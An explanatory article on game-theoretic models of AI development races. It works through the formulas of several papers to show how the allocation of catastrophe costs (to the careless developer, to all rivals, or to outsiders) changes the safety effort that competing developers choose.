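# Who bears the cost of an AI catastrophe in race models

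## Races, safety effort and where a disaster's cost can fall

A race model of AI development is a simplified mathematical description of several developers competing to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Each developer chooses its safety effort, which is the care it takes to lower the chance that its AI causes a disaster. More care slows the developer down. Researchers use these models to study how much care developers take when they compete, and what would lead them to take more. The answers depend heavily on whom a disaster harms. In some models it ruins only the developer that caused it, in others it ruins every competitor, and some add the harm to people outside the race.

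*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls a competition a technological race when whoever develops the technology first gets the largest reward. An early lead may bring patents, customers who find it hard to switch, and first pick of scarce data, hardware and researchers. It may also bring very little, since a company that arrives late can free-ride on the leader's research. Askell and colleagues say they are analysing the more pessimistic case, where a lead is valuable. Race models generally are limited to that case, because developers who gain little by being first have little reason to skimp on safety.

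### Why developers cut care that they want everyone to keep

The builder of a race model makes a prediction by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. (The full name is Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.) In an equilibrium, all the developers may still be worse off than under some other set of choices that none of them can bring about alone.

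Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, starts from a Newsweek report on why hockey players went without helmets, even after a stick had injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Many of them believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said that going without was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Another, Don Awrey, announced after seeing Green that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that viewers of a Boston television channel knew he did not.

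Game theorists call the two-person version of this trap a prisoner's dilemma. Each person has one choice that is better for him whatever the other does, but each would like the other to choose the opposite, and both end up worse off than if both had chosen the opposite. Schelling calls the effect of one person's choice on another's payoff an externality. In a prisoner's dilemma, that effect is larger than what each person gains from his own choice.

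Safety effort among AI developers can slide when one company moves money and staff from safety to speed. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, which gives them a reason to make the same cut. Askell and colleagues point out that once all the companies have made it, their positions are about the same as if nobody had cut anything, but their systems are more dangerous.

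People inside the companies describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories held that no single lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". The petition was titled "Pacing the Frontier", where pacing means advancing AI capabilities no faster than safety work allows. Two months later the chief executive of Anthropic, one of those companies, proposed three steps toward pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed Anthropic to only one of them unilaterally, giving outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. The later steps, which include limits on the speed of progress, need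 other companies and governments.

The AI race is not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that if a shared disaster is likely enough, the race becomes a different game in which mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. In most of the models, though, all the competitors want care to be taken, but taking it alone would put any one of them at too great a disadvantage.

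Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability law and market pressure have put more of the cost of a failure back on the company responsible. If they are right, it matters a great deal who would bear the cost of an AI disaster.

### Private, shared and outside loss

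Askell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. To turn the example into a race, suppose five courier firms compete in a town where every delivery has to cross the same bridge, and one of them saves time by skipping its brake checks.

A private loss falls only on the competitor that caused it, as when a courier firm's van rolls into a ditch and the firm loses the van. A shared loss falls on every competitor. If the van crashes on the bridge and closes it for good, all five firms lose their business, including the four with excellent brakes. An outside loss falls on people who weren't competing and had nothing to win, such as pedestrians hit by the van. One crash can cause all three kinds of loss.

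Race models differ in which of these losses they contain. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game from earlier work by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, and it gives a higher payoff in that round whatever the rival does (2.4 versus 1.0 if the rival plays safe, 2.0 versus 0.6 if it does not). Its only drawback is a private risk that builds up over the rounds.

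In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a disaster that hurts both competing firms. The firms choose how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms, including the one behind, face a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The model includes no losses to anyone else, but Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of the harm to society into account. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), also studies a disaster that reaches every firm. In Dziuda's account in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, it reaches even firms that have left the market.

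### How much of the loss a developer bears

The internalized share is the fraction of the total disaster loss that falls on the developer that caused it, and that the developer therefore considers in its decision. The total includes the developer's own loss, its rivals' losses and the losses of people outside the race. The internalized share is easy to confuse with two other quantities, and the courier firm example can help distinguish them.

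Suppose the careless firm is worth $1 million and the crash on the bridge destroys all of it. Each of the four rivals also loses $1 million, and people on the pavement suffer harm worth $95 million, for a total of $100 million.

- The internalized share is 1%, because the firm bears $1 million out of $100 million.
- The firm has lost 100% of its stake, meaning everything it had to lose, including what it expected to win.
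- The rivals have lost $4 million between them, which is also everything they had.

Without the pedestrians, the total harm drops to $5 million and the internalized share rises to 20%, but the firm is still bankrupt. If the van ends up in the ditch instead of on the bridge, and the whole firm is still lost, the share is 100%. In each version, a firm that cares only about its own money has the same $1 million at risk from its own brakes. The versions differ in how far that $1 million falls short of the harm the firm can do.

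With the closed bridge, unlike the ditch, a rival's bad brakes can ruin the firm too. Writers about AI races disagree sharply about whether this makes anyone more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, treats the course of a race as decided by whether the failing player alone bears the cost or all players do.

An AI developer who died in a catastrophe would lose everything, but if eight billion other people died as well, the developer would bear only a minute part of the total harm. A decision that weighs only the developer's own death leaves out nearly all of that harm, so the developer's personal risk is less reassuring than some people find it. A company's financial losses are also limited. Askell and colleagues suggest that if a company's ability to pay caps the expected cost of a catastrophic failure, the company may give such failures too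 little weight. Once a developer has lost its whole stake, other people bear any further damage, so the share of the harm that the developer internalizes shrinks as the disaster grows.

All this assumes that developers care only about their own gains and losses. Askell and colleagues do not find that plausible, since companies consist of people, many of whom care what their products do to others. They adopt the assumption anyway, as a kind of worst case. A developer that did care about strangers would count some of the outside loss as its own, even if no law required it to.

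### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model simple enough to solve by hand. The paper began as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *m* (the paper's µ), and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. The losing teams' safety levels affect only who wins.

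The size of *m* determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. With *m* = 0.5, for example, ability can put the most capable team at most half a point ahead of the least capable one, while going from no precautions to total safety lowers a team's score by a full point. A less capable team can therefore easily win by taking fewer precautions.

A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds. After a disaster every team gets 0, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The prize, which is the utility a team gains by winning rather than losing when there is no disaster, is therefore *e*.

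In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This assumption is somewhat plausible, since Armstrong and colleagues remark that AI researchers have a fair idea of their resources but don't know how hard AI is to build, so they more or less don't know how capable they are of building it. In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more.

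Since the teams have no information that distinguishes them, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

The cut helps only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its best rival. Whatever the rival's capability, the chance that the team's own capability is less than ε below it is ε/*m*. The team's expected payoff is *s* if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if it loses, a difference of *se*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × *se*/*m*.

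But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its project's chance of success is now lower by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

If the gain were larger than the cost, every team would cut further, and if it were smaller, every team would add some safety back. In equilibrium they are equal:

*se*/*m* = 1/*n*, and so *s* = *m*/(*en*).

When *m* is at least as large as *en*, the formula gives 1 or more, and the teams simply choose total safety.

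The teams eventually stop cutting safety because the value of winning depends on *s* itself. A team that wins with hardly any precautions will probably cause a disaster, so winning is worth less as safety falls, and at some point a further cut no longer benefits the team.

With *m* = 0.5 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5/(1 × 2) = 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.1, which raises the chance to 90%. If enmity is halved to 0.5, two teams choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With *e* = 1, two teams would choose total safety only if *m* were 2 or more.

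In the two-team case at full enmity, a team at *s* = 0.25 facing a rival at the same level has half a chance of winning and then a quarter of a chance of success, so its expected utility is 0.125. If both teams chose total safety, each would get 0.5, four times as much. But neither would stay there, because a team that dropped to 0.75 while its rival kept to 1 would win seven times out of eight and raise its expected utility to about 0.66. A team that chose total safety against a rival at 0.25 would never win, because it would be 0.75 points behind and superior capability can make up at most 0.5.

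The disaster in this model is formally a shared loss, because every team's utility goes to 0. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the model to study a pledge by firms to give away part of any enormous AI profits. They also take the zeros to imply that the disaster affects all the firms equally, and add that it need not be the end of the world. A disaster that led to a complete ban on the technology would fit the model.

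At *e* = 1, though, the sharing is rather nominal. A team that loses to a successful rival already has a utility of 0, so a disaster reduces only the winner's utility. This setting makes disaster no worse for a team than a rival's complete victory, which is a strange assumption about a catastrophe that might kill the team. Lowering *e* makes disaster the worse outcome, but a low *e* can mean either that disaster is terrible compared with the prize or that teams don't much mind their rivals succeeding. A team that would gain 1 from winning and nothing from losing, but would lose 9 in a disaster, has an *e* of 0.1 once its utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. So does a team that merely likes its rivals and would be nearly as happy to see them succeed. Armstrong and colleagues discuss *e* as a matter of relations between teams, which building trust or merging projects could reduce.

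The model includes only the teams' utilities, so no value of *e* accounts for outside losses unless the teams care about outsiders. Two self-interested teams with *m* = 0.5 and *e* = 1 choose *s* = 0.25 whether the disaster would only close down their industry or would also kill millions of people who had no part in the race.

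## The view that the careless developer pays

In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, whoever caused it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that a developer that skips precautions risks only its own winnings, and that its rivals keep theirs if a disaster follows. If the threat of private loss is enough to make competing developers careful, it should do so in this kind of race.

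Han and colleagues justify the assumption only briefly, saying that a dangerous system is a greater threat to its creator, although rivals and society may suffer too. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add that a climate disaster threatens all the parties together, whereas the risk from AI is directed more towards individual developers or users. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains a similar contrast with nuclear weapons: nuclear powers are not very exposed to accidental harm from their own arsenals, but many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users.

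The mention of users does not fit this argument well, because harm to them is a loss outside the company. The assumption of private loss fits best where a failure mainly damages a company's product and reputation, and some firms have lost heavily from disasters they caused. It fits much less well where the failure kills people with no connection to the company.

### How the race works

Two developers each have *W* rounds of work to complete. In every round, each is either safe or careless. Being safe costs *c* and completes one round's worth of work. Being careless costs nothing and completes *s* rounds' worth, where *s* is greater than 1, so a developer that is careless throughout finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. In every round they also split a benefit *b* from the market, in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first wins the prize *B*, and in a tie each gets half.

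Carelessness carries two risks. One is a disaster that wipes out everything the careless developer has earned. Its probability is *p*<sub>r</sub> for a developer careless in every round, and half that for one careless half the time. The other is that people find out about the carelessness and don't use the product, so the developer earns nothing that round. This has probability *p*<sub>fo</sub> in each round.

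Han and colleagues compare three strategies: always safe, always careless, and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer is safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

The developers in this model imitate each other, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model calculate their best choice. In a population of, say, 100 developers that race in pairs, one developer from time to time compares its payoff with another's. The further behind it is, the more likely it is to adopt the other's strategy. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. The model therefore predicts where a population will drift, which is not quite the same as an equilibrium. In large populations, imitation favours whichever of two strategies would earn more if half the population followed each.

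### Short races

Han and colleagues call a race short when the prize divided by the number of rounds is far larger than the market benefit. In their main example, the prize *B* is 10,000, the number of rounds *W* is 100 and the market benefit *b* is 4, so the prize is worth 100 per round. The market benefit, the cost of safety and the risk of detection then matter so little that we can leave them out.

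Let *x* be half the prize divided by *W*, which is what each of two safe developers earns per round when they tie. The average earnings per round are then:

| | Against a safe rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | *x* | 0 |
| Careless developer | 2*sx*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) | *sx*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) |

A careless developer beats a safe one and takes the whole prize instead of half, which explains the factor of 2. It also finishes *s* times sooner, so its earnings per round are *s* times as high. It keeps them only if there is no disaster, which has probability 1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>. Two careless developers tie and split the prize equally.

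We can now find when safety is better for the developers as a group. Two safe developers earn *x* each and two careless ones earn *sx*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) each, so safety is collectively better when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>), or

*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/*s*.

For imitation to favour safety, the risk has to be higher. If half the population is safe, a safe developer earns *x* in half its races and nothing in the others. A careless developer earns 2*sx*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) in half its races and *sx*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) in the others. Safety therefore does better when 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>), or

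*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, which divide the possible levels of risk into three zones.

When the probability of disaster is above 0.78, safety is collectively better and spreads by imitation. Han and colleagues call this the compliance zone. Below 0.33, in the innovation zone, carelessness is collectively better and also spreads by imitation. In the dilemma zone between these thresholds, developers would all do better if they were all safe, but imitation makes them careless. For example, at a risk of 0.6, two safe developers earn *x* each. A careless developer facing a safe one earns 1.2*x*, so others copy it, and once everyone is careless they earn 0.6*x* each.

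Han and colleagues want regulation to enforce safety only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone developers already act safely, so a rule would have no effect. In the innovation zone a rule would slow developers down and, in the model, reduce their earnings. This is sensible advice for a regulator who knows *p*<sub>r</sub> and *s* and agrees that developers' earnings are the right measure of what is good for society.

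The compliance zone also does not guarantee that developers will be safe. A lone safe developer among careless ones never wins the prize and so earns almost nothing, while a careless developer with a 95% chance of losing everything still has a 5% chance of keeping something. In a short race, universal carelessness is therefore an equilibrium at almost any level of private risk. Imitation favours safety when that risk is above 0.78 only because safe developers do so well against each other once there are enough of them.

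More competitors make things worse by raising the upper threshold, while the lower one stays the same. With *N* developers, the upper threshold is 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*. For two developers, *N* × *H* is 3, as before. For five it is about 11.4, and the threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94. It approaches 1 as the number of developers grows. A larger group is more likely to contain a careless developer, and one is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. So even when the careless developer bears every loss in the model, five competitors stay careful only if carelessness is almost certain to ruin them.

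### When safe rivals lose too

In a supplement to the paper, Han and colleagues extend the disaster's harm to the safe rival, which loses a fraction γ (gamma) of its own payoff, while the careless developer still loses everything. The loss is private when γ = 0, as before, and shared when γ = 1, with both developers losing everything. A safe developer racing a careless one therefore keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − γ*p*<sub>r</sub> of what it would otherwise earn.

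In a short race this changes almost nothing, and both thresholds stay the same. A safe developer facing a careless one has already lost the prize, so it can lose only its small market earnings in a disaster. The abstract of the journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, still describes the results as robust to collective setbacks.

They are less robust in a long race. Suppose the prize is again 10,000 but a million rounds away, so it is worth 0.01 per round and developers now care about their regular income. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and no detection, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two careless ones earn 2 each unless there is a disaster. Carelessness is collectively better whenever its risk is below 0.5.

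A conditionally safe developer earns 1 per round against its own kind. Against a careless rival it is careless too from the second round on, so it earns about 2, reduced to 2(1 − γ*p*<sub>r</sub>) by the rival's possible disaster. A careless developer earns about 2(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) against either. Imitation favours conditional safety when

1 + 2(1 − γ*p*<sub>r</sub>) > 4(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>), or *p*<sub>r</sub> > 1/(4 − 2γ).

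The formulas in the supplement give these thresholds for the two safe strategies:

| Fraction γ that a safe rival loses | Risk needed for conditional safety | Risk needed for unconditional safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Developers are careless over a wider range of risks when a disaster also hurts their rivals, because developers copy whoever is doing better. If only the careless developer suffers, it falls behind its safe rivals, and others copy them instead. The safe rivals have less of an advantage when the disaster hurts them too, so others have less reason to copy them.

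This extension adds harm to the rivals, but the careless developer still loses its entire payoff at every value of γ. Its internalized share of the loss falls only because the total loss grows. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if part of a fixed loss moved from the careless developer to others.

Han and colleagues treat the extra carelessness as an improvement. In a long race with private loss, there is a range of risks (0.25 to 0.5 in this example) where carelessness would give the group a higher payoff but imitation favours conditional safety. They want policy to promote risk-taking in that range. The range disappears as γ rises to 1, and they conclude that sharing the risk raises social welfare.

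A conditionally safe developer facing a careless one is careless in every round but the first, yet its payoff includes no risk of causing a disaster itself. The group's later papers suggest a rationale that is hard to defend when the finish is a million rounds away. In those papers, the risk depends on the winner's carelessness, and the conditional developer always stays slightly behind. If the conditional developer ran the same risk as the rival it copies, the required risk would be 0.5 instead of 0.25, even with purely private losses.

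The other peculiarity is that γ applies only to rivals that stick to a safe strategy. Two developers that are always careless lose nothing extra from each other's disasters. Han and colleagues do not work out what happens if careless rivals also bear the loss, but the algebra is short. Suppose that each careless developer runs its own independent risk, and that its disaster takes the same fraction γ from any rival, careless or not. Then as γ rises from 0 to 1, the threshold for conditional safety falls from 0.5 to 0.29, and the threshold for unconditional safety falls slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. Even in a short race, the upper threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.71.

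The finding that shared losses encourage carelessness seems rather fragile. It depends on the assumption that one developer's disaster can hurt a safe rival but doesn't add to the risk a careless rival already faces. If careless developers can also ruin each other, a population of them does worse, and imitation starts to favor safe developers sooner.

### Losses that the model leaves out

Neither version of the model includes anyone outside the race. Han and colleagues say that carelessness is better for society when the risk is low, but they measure the benefit to society by averaging the developers' payoffs.

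Suppose that, in the short race with *s* = 1.5, the winnings a careless developer loses in a disaster are only a tenth of the total damage, and outsiders bear the rest. The internalized share is then 10%. Counting everyone's losses, the risk above which safety is collectively better is the old threshold multiplied by the internalized share, so it falls from 33% to about 3%. With an internalized share of 1%, it falls to about 0.3%. The risk at which imitation favours safety stays at 78%, so most of the former innovation zone becomes part of the dilemma zone.

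The model also limits the careless developer's loss to its winnings, so its payoff can't fall below zero. Zero is about what a safe developer gets in a short race when it loses to a careless one. A real company might also lose the business it had before the race, and its managers might lose their freedom or their lives. Such losses would push the payoff below zero and could deter a developer that has little hope of winning safely. In this respect the model understates how much a private disaster could discourage carelessness, so it doesn't show that private loss never deters carelessness.

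The innovation zone is also hard to apply to a catastrophe for another reason. Carelessness can be collectively better in a short race only because the payoffs are averages per round. Two careless developers share the same prize as two safe ones, but they get it sooner. Averaging per round makes sense for firms that go from one contest to the next and accept an occasional failure in exchange for a faster pace. If there is only one race and nobody minds waiting, carelessness adds a chance of disaster without increasing the prize, so safety is collectively better at any level of risk.

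### Later work by the same group

The group's later models mostly keep the private loss and change other things. In their 2020 paper, Han and colleagues let safe developers punish careless ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher. If punishment slows both equally, and enough to stop them, then for a large prize the upper threshold drops to the lower one, from 0.78 to 0.33 in the example. The dilemma zone disappears because a careless developer can no longer win the prize from a safe rival who is prepared to punish, even though the developer's loss in a disaster is the same as before.

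Punishment can also suppress carelessness in the innovation zone, an effect the group calls over-regulation. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this research, describes how to avoid this by applying sanctions only where developers have voluntarily committed to safety. In the model, this greatly reduces carelessness in the dilemma zone without over-regulating the innovation zone. But the zones still count only the developers' earnings, so some of what the group calls over-regulation might seem reasonable to a bystander.

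*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) still has careless developers bear only their own losses, but it changes who competes with whom. Arranging the developers on a grid, where each races only its neighbours, makes hardly any difference. In networks where a few developers have very many connections and most have few, carelessness becomes less common at almost all levels of risk and speed. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-chosen minority of firms.

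The most direct test of private loss is an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which paired up online participants and analysed the choices of 338 of them. The round payoffs were the same as in the long race above, but this race was short. It lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units. A winner who had been careless in every round then had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The chance was proportionally lower for a winner who had been careless in only some rounds.

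Players who finished behind faced no risk of losing their earnings, however careless they had been, so a player could do better by letting the other win. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always careless each earn 18 units from the rounds and 50 from the split prize. With a 90% chance of losing it all, each has an expected payoff of 6.8 units. A player who is safe in the first round and careless afterwards finishes half a step behind an always-careless rival, and is certain to keep the 16.6 units it earns.

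The imitation model predicts that private risk has a large effect. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that, at the model's main settings, players choose carelessness 99.2% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98.0% at 60%, and 1.9% at 90%. But in the comparison they had planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between people facing 60% and people facing 90%. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

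The rival's last move did predict careless choices. When a participant had just been safe and the two players were level, the odds of a careless choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been careless. Players who were behind also tended to be more careless than players who were ahead. These findings do not establish cause and effect, because they come from exploratory analyses and each player's moves depend on the whole history of the race. People did not ignore private risk altogether, since the median player was noticeably more careless at 10% than at 60% or 90%. The experiment's stakes were also much milder than a developer's, because participants risked losing the payment for an online task rather than a company. Still, if people behaved as the model predicts at its main settings, raising the private risk from 60% to 90% should have made an enormous difference.

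Fernández Domingos and Han note as a limitation that they studied private risk, while many real safety failures harm other developers or society. *Trust or Check?* (2026) adds one such group, users, to an imitation model. They decide over repeated interactions whether to trust an AI system and whether to check on its developer. When checking is easy, developers have reason to be safe and users adopt the systems that deserve their trust. When checking is hard, AI companies can shift more and more of the risk onto their users.

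## The view that a shared catastrophe restrains everyone once the risk is high enough

When a disaster would ruin every competitor, even a careful developer can lose everything through a rival's carelessness. It therefore has reason to want its rivals to slow down, and to slow down itself if they would do the same. Several economists, philosophers and security researchers have concluded that self-interest could restrain such a race without regulation or concern for outsiders, if the risk is high enough.

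Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce the argument to a single inequality in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country works at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. Countries working at the same pace have equal chances of being first, but a country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

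Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20%. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4. The general formula for this temptation is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *c* is smaller than the temptation, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, a country that expects its rival to stay at baseline should stay there too. With *c* = 3, for example, a country can expect these payoffs:

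| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at baseline | 6 | 0.6 |
| Accelerate | 5.4 | 3 |

Each country now does best by matching its rival. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, and both countries prefer the one in which neither accelerates.

Raising *c* further makes a race worse, but it doesn't give a country a reason to hold back if its rival accelerates. The country loses *c* whatever it does, so accelerating still leaves it 2.4 better off. In this model, a large enough shared loss creates a safe equilibrium but never removes the dangerous one.

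That result assumes that one accelerating country is enough to create the full risk, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of the model. If a second accelerating country added more than 2.4 to the cost, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated, and the dangerous equilibrium would disappear. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on how much danger a developer can remove by slowing down alone.

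*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a rough idea of how high the risk has to be. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the winner has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI. That 10% threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't building anything. In a comment under the post, the author adds that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, a pause could become the only equilibrium at high enough risks. Each side would then remove a separate danger by stopping.

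Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states racing towards superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, are in a coordination game of this sort, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the premises of people who want the United States to race, namely that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. If so, a rival has good reason to attack a state's project before it succeeds. Winning would also be dangerous for the winner, because an AI that could overwhelm the world's armies could also overwhelm the state that built it, and even an AI that stayed under control might give a handful of people enough power to end democracy at home.

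Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, interpreted to fit their text, give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that even quite imperfect verification could support a treaty. But the threshold is this low because of the payoffs they chose. If racing alone gave a state 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50%.

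### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In the RAND model, a country that slows down alone makes nobody safer. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a disaster ends both firms' profits, the more advanced firm can reduce the danger on its own, at least for a while. This is because the risk depends on how far the leading AI is ahead of safety research.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. The safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. Once the leader is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time if none has occurred yet. The hazard may rise as the leader gets further above the threshold. Two firms that pace together move along the threshold at speed *g* and run no risk.

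A firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit of capability it adds and shrinks at rate β for each unit its rival adds. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms' profits rise when they advance together. In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both pace, it grows at a rate of 0.5.

A race that gets steadily more dangerous has no single hazard to compare with these growth rates, so Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a perpetual race, starting from the safety threshold, worth as much to the firms as the race with the rising hazard. Because firms discount future profits, early dangers affect the effective hazard more than later ones.

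The paper's main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. It is 0.5 in the example. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and pacing together forever is not. The firms aren't trapped in this case, because the extra growth is worth the risk to them and both would choose to race even if each could rely on the other to hold back.

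The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, or 1 in the example. This is the growth a firm gives up when it slows to the pace of safety research while its rival keeps racing. The firm loses the benefit of its own faster progress, and its rival's progress still hurts it. If the effective hazard is above 1, slowing down is worth even this loss, so a leader facing a rival that will always race can gain by staying on the threshold for a while. Perpetual racing is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

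Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. (The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the current threshold, and not on how they got there.)

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader starts exactly on the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival, and considers pacing until the rival catches up. If the rival will race forever and the leader will resume racing once they are level, pacing is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 from racing from the start. If the rival will instead start pacing when it draws level, the same calculation gives about 0.370 for pacing, which is 7% more than racing. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, so the leader's best choice depends on what its rival will do.

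The example's numbers are hard to relate to real companies because Fudenberg and Koh don't express them in years. If a firm discounts future profits at 10% a year, the example's discount rate of 3 implies that one unit of time is 30 years, and the cutoffs are hazards of about 1.7% and 3.3% a year. But racing then adds less than 7% a year to a firm's profit, even if its rival doesn't advance, and that is very slow growth for AI.

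Suppose instead that a firm's own racing raises its profit at a rate of 100% a year and its rival's racing lowers it at a rate of 95% a year, with safety research again advancing half as fast as a racing firm. The lower cutoff is then 2.5% a year and the upper one is 50% a year, which means about a 39% chance of disaster within a year. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so it grows with how much each firm's progress hurts the other's profits. When firms gain mostly at each other's expense, a fairly low risk is enough for both to prefer pacing, but only an extreme risk would make perpetual racing unstable.

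### How one firm's fear protects the other

When a firm pauses, its rival controls the risk. Pausing is less reckless if the loss is shared, because a disaster would also end the rival's profits. The rival therefore has its own reasons not to go too far beyond the safety threshold, and its caution protects the firm that paused.

Fudenberg and Koh use this to work out the minimum payoff each firm can secure in any equilibrium, including those in which firms respond to past behaviour. No firm would accept less, so this minimum also puts a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date. This part of the analysis assumes that safety research advances more than half as fast as a racing firm, and that firms discount the future fairly heavily. In the middle range, however, perpetual racing is still an equilibrium, so the ceiling can be no lower than the risk of a perpetual race.

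The firms in this model want only profit, so the case for self-restraint doesn't depend on good intentions, although some concern for society's losses would make pacing easier to sustain. But the firms hold back only as far as it suits them. At an effective hazard of 0.4 in the example, both prefer to race, however much a disaster would harm outsiders.

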